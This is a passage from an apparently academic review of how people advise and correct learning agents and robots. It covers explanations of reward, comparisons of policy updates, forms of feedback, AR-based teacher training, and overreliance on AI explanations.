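The fault may also lie in the agent's reward. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people will teach more efficiently if they can see where a robot's reward differs from what they want. As a step towards testing this, they propose ways to measure how well people understand an agent's reward. One such measure is how well people predict what the agent will do in an unfamiliar setting. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people watch a robot trade off crossing mud against taking extra steps, and then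 predict its path through a new environment.

How useful this knowledge is depends on the form of the advice. Suppose a robot will take up to two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, and its supervisor thinks it should take up to five. A supervisor who can enter the number 5 directly doesn't need to know the robot's current number, but one who can only say "avoid mud more" or "avoid mud less" does. Explanations of the reward should therefore help most when advice is relative to the current policy, as evaluative feedback often is. An experiment that varied both the explanation and the form of advice could test this.

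### Telling whether the advice worked

People often think that a robot has learned from them when it hasn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on teaching robots. In some of them, the robot's behaviour was scripted, so teaching could not change it. The robot's gaze and responsive movements still gave an impression of learning, and teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. A robot's gaze can therefore mislead a teacher unless the gaze reflects what the learning program is doing.

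Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested ways to show people how their advice had changed an agent. The 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, they watched it play and replaced any actions they disagreed with. The program then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections so far. This could make the agent worse overall, because a policy that fits the corrections on one board may do badly on others.

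Participants in three of the four groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call a *salient contrast*. The control group saw no comparison and had to accept every update.

| Group | Harmful updates recognised | Final agent's score |
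|---|---|---|
| Same board | 42.0% | not stated |
| Random board | not stated | 9.02 |
| Salient contrast | 72.7% | 9.77 |
| No comparison, no choice | – | 8.11 |

The 42 per cent is striking because the researchers had warned people that updates could make the agent worse. The agent often did improve on the board people had just corrected, and seeing this apparently persuaded them that it had improved in general. They also felt that this display best showed how their feedback had changed the agent, so ratings were again a poor guide to choosing a display.

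The gap between the contrast group and the control group overstates the value of the explanation, because the control group couldn't reject bad updates. The contrast group still ended with significantly better agents than the random-board group, which is a fairer comparison because it could also reject updates. But the main tests of people's judgements treat every choice as independent, just as the study of arrows treated every game as independent, so they overstate how certain the results are.

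A harder problem for practical use is that the program used the true scoring rule to select the contrasting board. A real system is still learning what the person wants, so it can't calculate where the new policy will disappoint them most. It could instead show situations where the two policies act most differently, though some of those differences will be harmless.

All the participants corrected the agent in the same way, so the study meets the standard of a direct test in this respect. But the comparison came after each correction, and the study doesn't separate better corrections from better decisions about which updates to keep. Its firmest finding is that a well-chosen comparison helps people reject harmful updates.

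### Judging actions or recommending them

The quality of advice also depends on its form. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), 20 people advised an agent that had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The car has to rock back and forth to gain speed, and the best policy is to keep accelerating in the direction it is already moving. The researchers explained this solution to everyone beforehand. Ten participants then judged whether the agent's last action was right or wrong, and the other ten recommended whether it should go left or right next.

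The recommendations were about twice as accurate as the judgements, and people gave them on more than twice as many steps. Bignold and colleagues suspect that timing caused the gap. People had half a second to respond to each step, so some advice reached the agent one step late. A late "go left" is usually still right, because the best direction changes only when the car turns, but a late "wrong" applies to the next action, which may have been right. Everyone had heard the solution, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge.

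A delay of one step could make people's feedback much less accurate. An untrained agent chooses more or less at random among three actions: left, right and no acceleration. If only one is correct at each step, a person who judges every action perfectly but one step late will give the correct signal only when two successive actions are both correct or both wrong, which has a probability of 1/9 + 4/9, or about 56 per cent. Spreading each signal over several recent actions, as TAMER does, might recover much of the lost accuracy. The study therefore shows that recommendations tolerate delay, but not whether people are worse at judging actions than at recommending them.

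On average, 66 per cent of the judgements were positive, which matches Thomaz and Breazeal's finding that people prefer rewarding to punishing. People also felt that the agent followed recommendations better than judgements, but the p-value was 0.1146. The researchers counted this difference as significant only because they set their threshold at exactly that value instead of the usual 0.05.

Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh studied the teacher's experience in *Interaction Algorithm Effect on Human Experience with Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Participants taught two agents by voice, criticizing one and recommending actions to the other, without knowing that both used the same learning algorithm. Participants found the agent that took recommendations less frustrating, easier to understand and more intelligent. Krening and Feigh list immediate response and compliance among the features that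 shape a teacher's experience.

A quick response shows the teacher that the agent has received the advice, so it serves as a small explanation, but it can also mislead. In Bignold's study, the agent always carried out a recommended action at once, whether or not it had learned to choose that action itself. A teacher who sees the agent obey at once may stop advising too early. To find out what the agent has learned, the teacher has to test it without further advice.

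### Training the teacher

*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) is the best example of how to score a direct test of whether explanations improve advice. The researchers trained a new policy on each person's demonstrations and counted how often the robot then succeeded by itself. They did not give people explanations of the agent, but the study shows how much a teacher can gain from information about what the learner needs.

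In simulation, the researchers first compared sets of demonstrations that all completed the task. When the path, grip and timing were consistent, the robot learned to grasp an object in 87.5 per cent of trials. When only the path varied, success fell to 10 per cent, and when only the grip or the timing varied, it fell to 2.5 per cent. A person can therefore complete the task in every demonstration and still teach this robot poorly.

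Twenty novices then practised with an augmented-reality headset. Half saw a corridor to move through, marks showing how to grip the object, and a speed bar. The other half practised just as much without these cues. Neither group had the cues in the tests that followed.

| Robot's success after learning from each group | Practice without cues | Practice with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 17% | 14% |
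| Lifting a prism, after practice | 15% | 75% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 25% | 91% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 0% | 55% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 46% | 85% |

These effects are much larger than those of any explanation in this section, and they lasted. Practice alone brought no improvement in the short term, presumably because people could not see that their varied movements were a problem for the robot. The cues showed people what to do but not why. An obvious next experiment would add a group that receives only a one-sentence explanation, such as "the robot learns poorly if you change your grip". If that worked nearly as well, it would be far cheaper than a headset and expert-designed cues.

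The results come from one kind of learning program and one robot, with ten people in each group. A different program might benefit from more varied demonstrations, and teachers trained to be consistent could then do worse.

### When explanations persuade people of the wrong thing

In a study of decision support, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people recommendations from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The recommendations improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

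*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to performance.

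The average loss does not apply directly to human-agent teams. It is measured against the better of the two working alone, which makes sense for a diagnosis that either a doctor or a program can make, but not for a kitchen where a barrier separates the cooks and neither can make soup alone. A teammate also sees the results of the agent's actions over many steps, and so has more chances to notice a wrong explanation than someone who judges a single recommendation and may never learn whether it was right.

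People probably also tend to accept plausible reasons when they give advice. Ghai's labellers anchored on a program they were supposed to be teaching, and Tabrez reports that in a game people played with robots, some trusted a robot's suggestions too much and others too little. Such mistakes also last longer when people give advice, because someone who wrongly approves an agent's reason may train it to repeat the mistake, while wrongly accepting a recommendation leads to one bad decision.

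A simple precaution is to have people give their own judgement before they see the agent's explanation. The supervisor of the warehouse robot would first write down why they think it stopped, and then read its explanation. If the two disagreed, the supervisor would have a reason to test the robot with a lamp or a dummy before advising it. This takes time and isn't practical during a shared task, but it would suit a review between shifts, when the supervisor is deciding what the robot should learn next.
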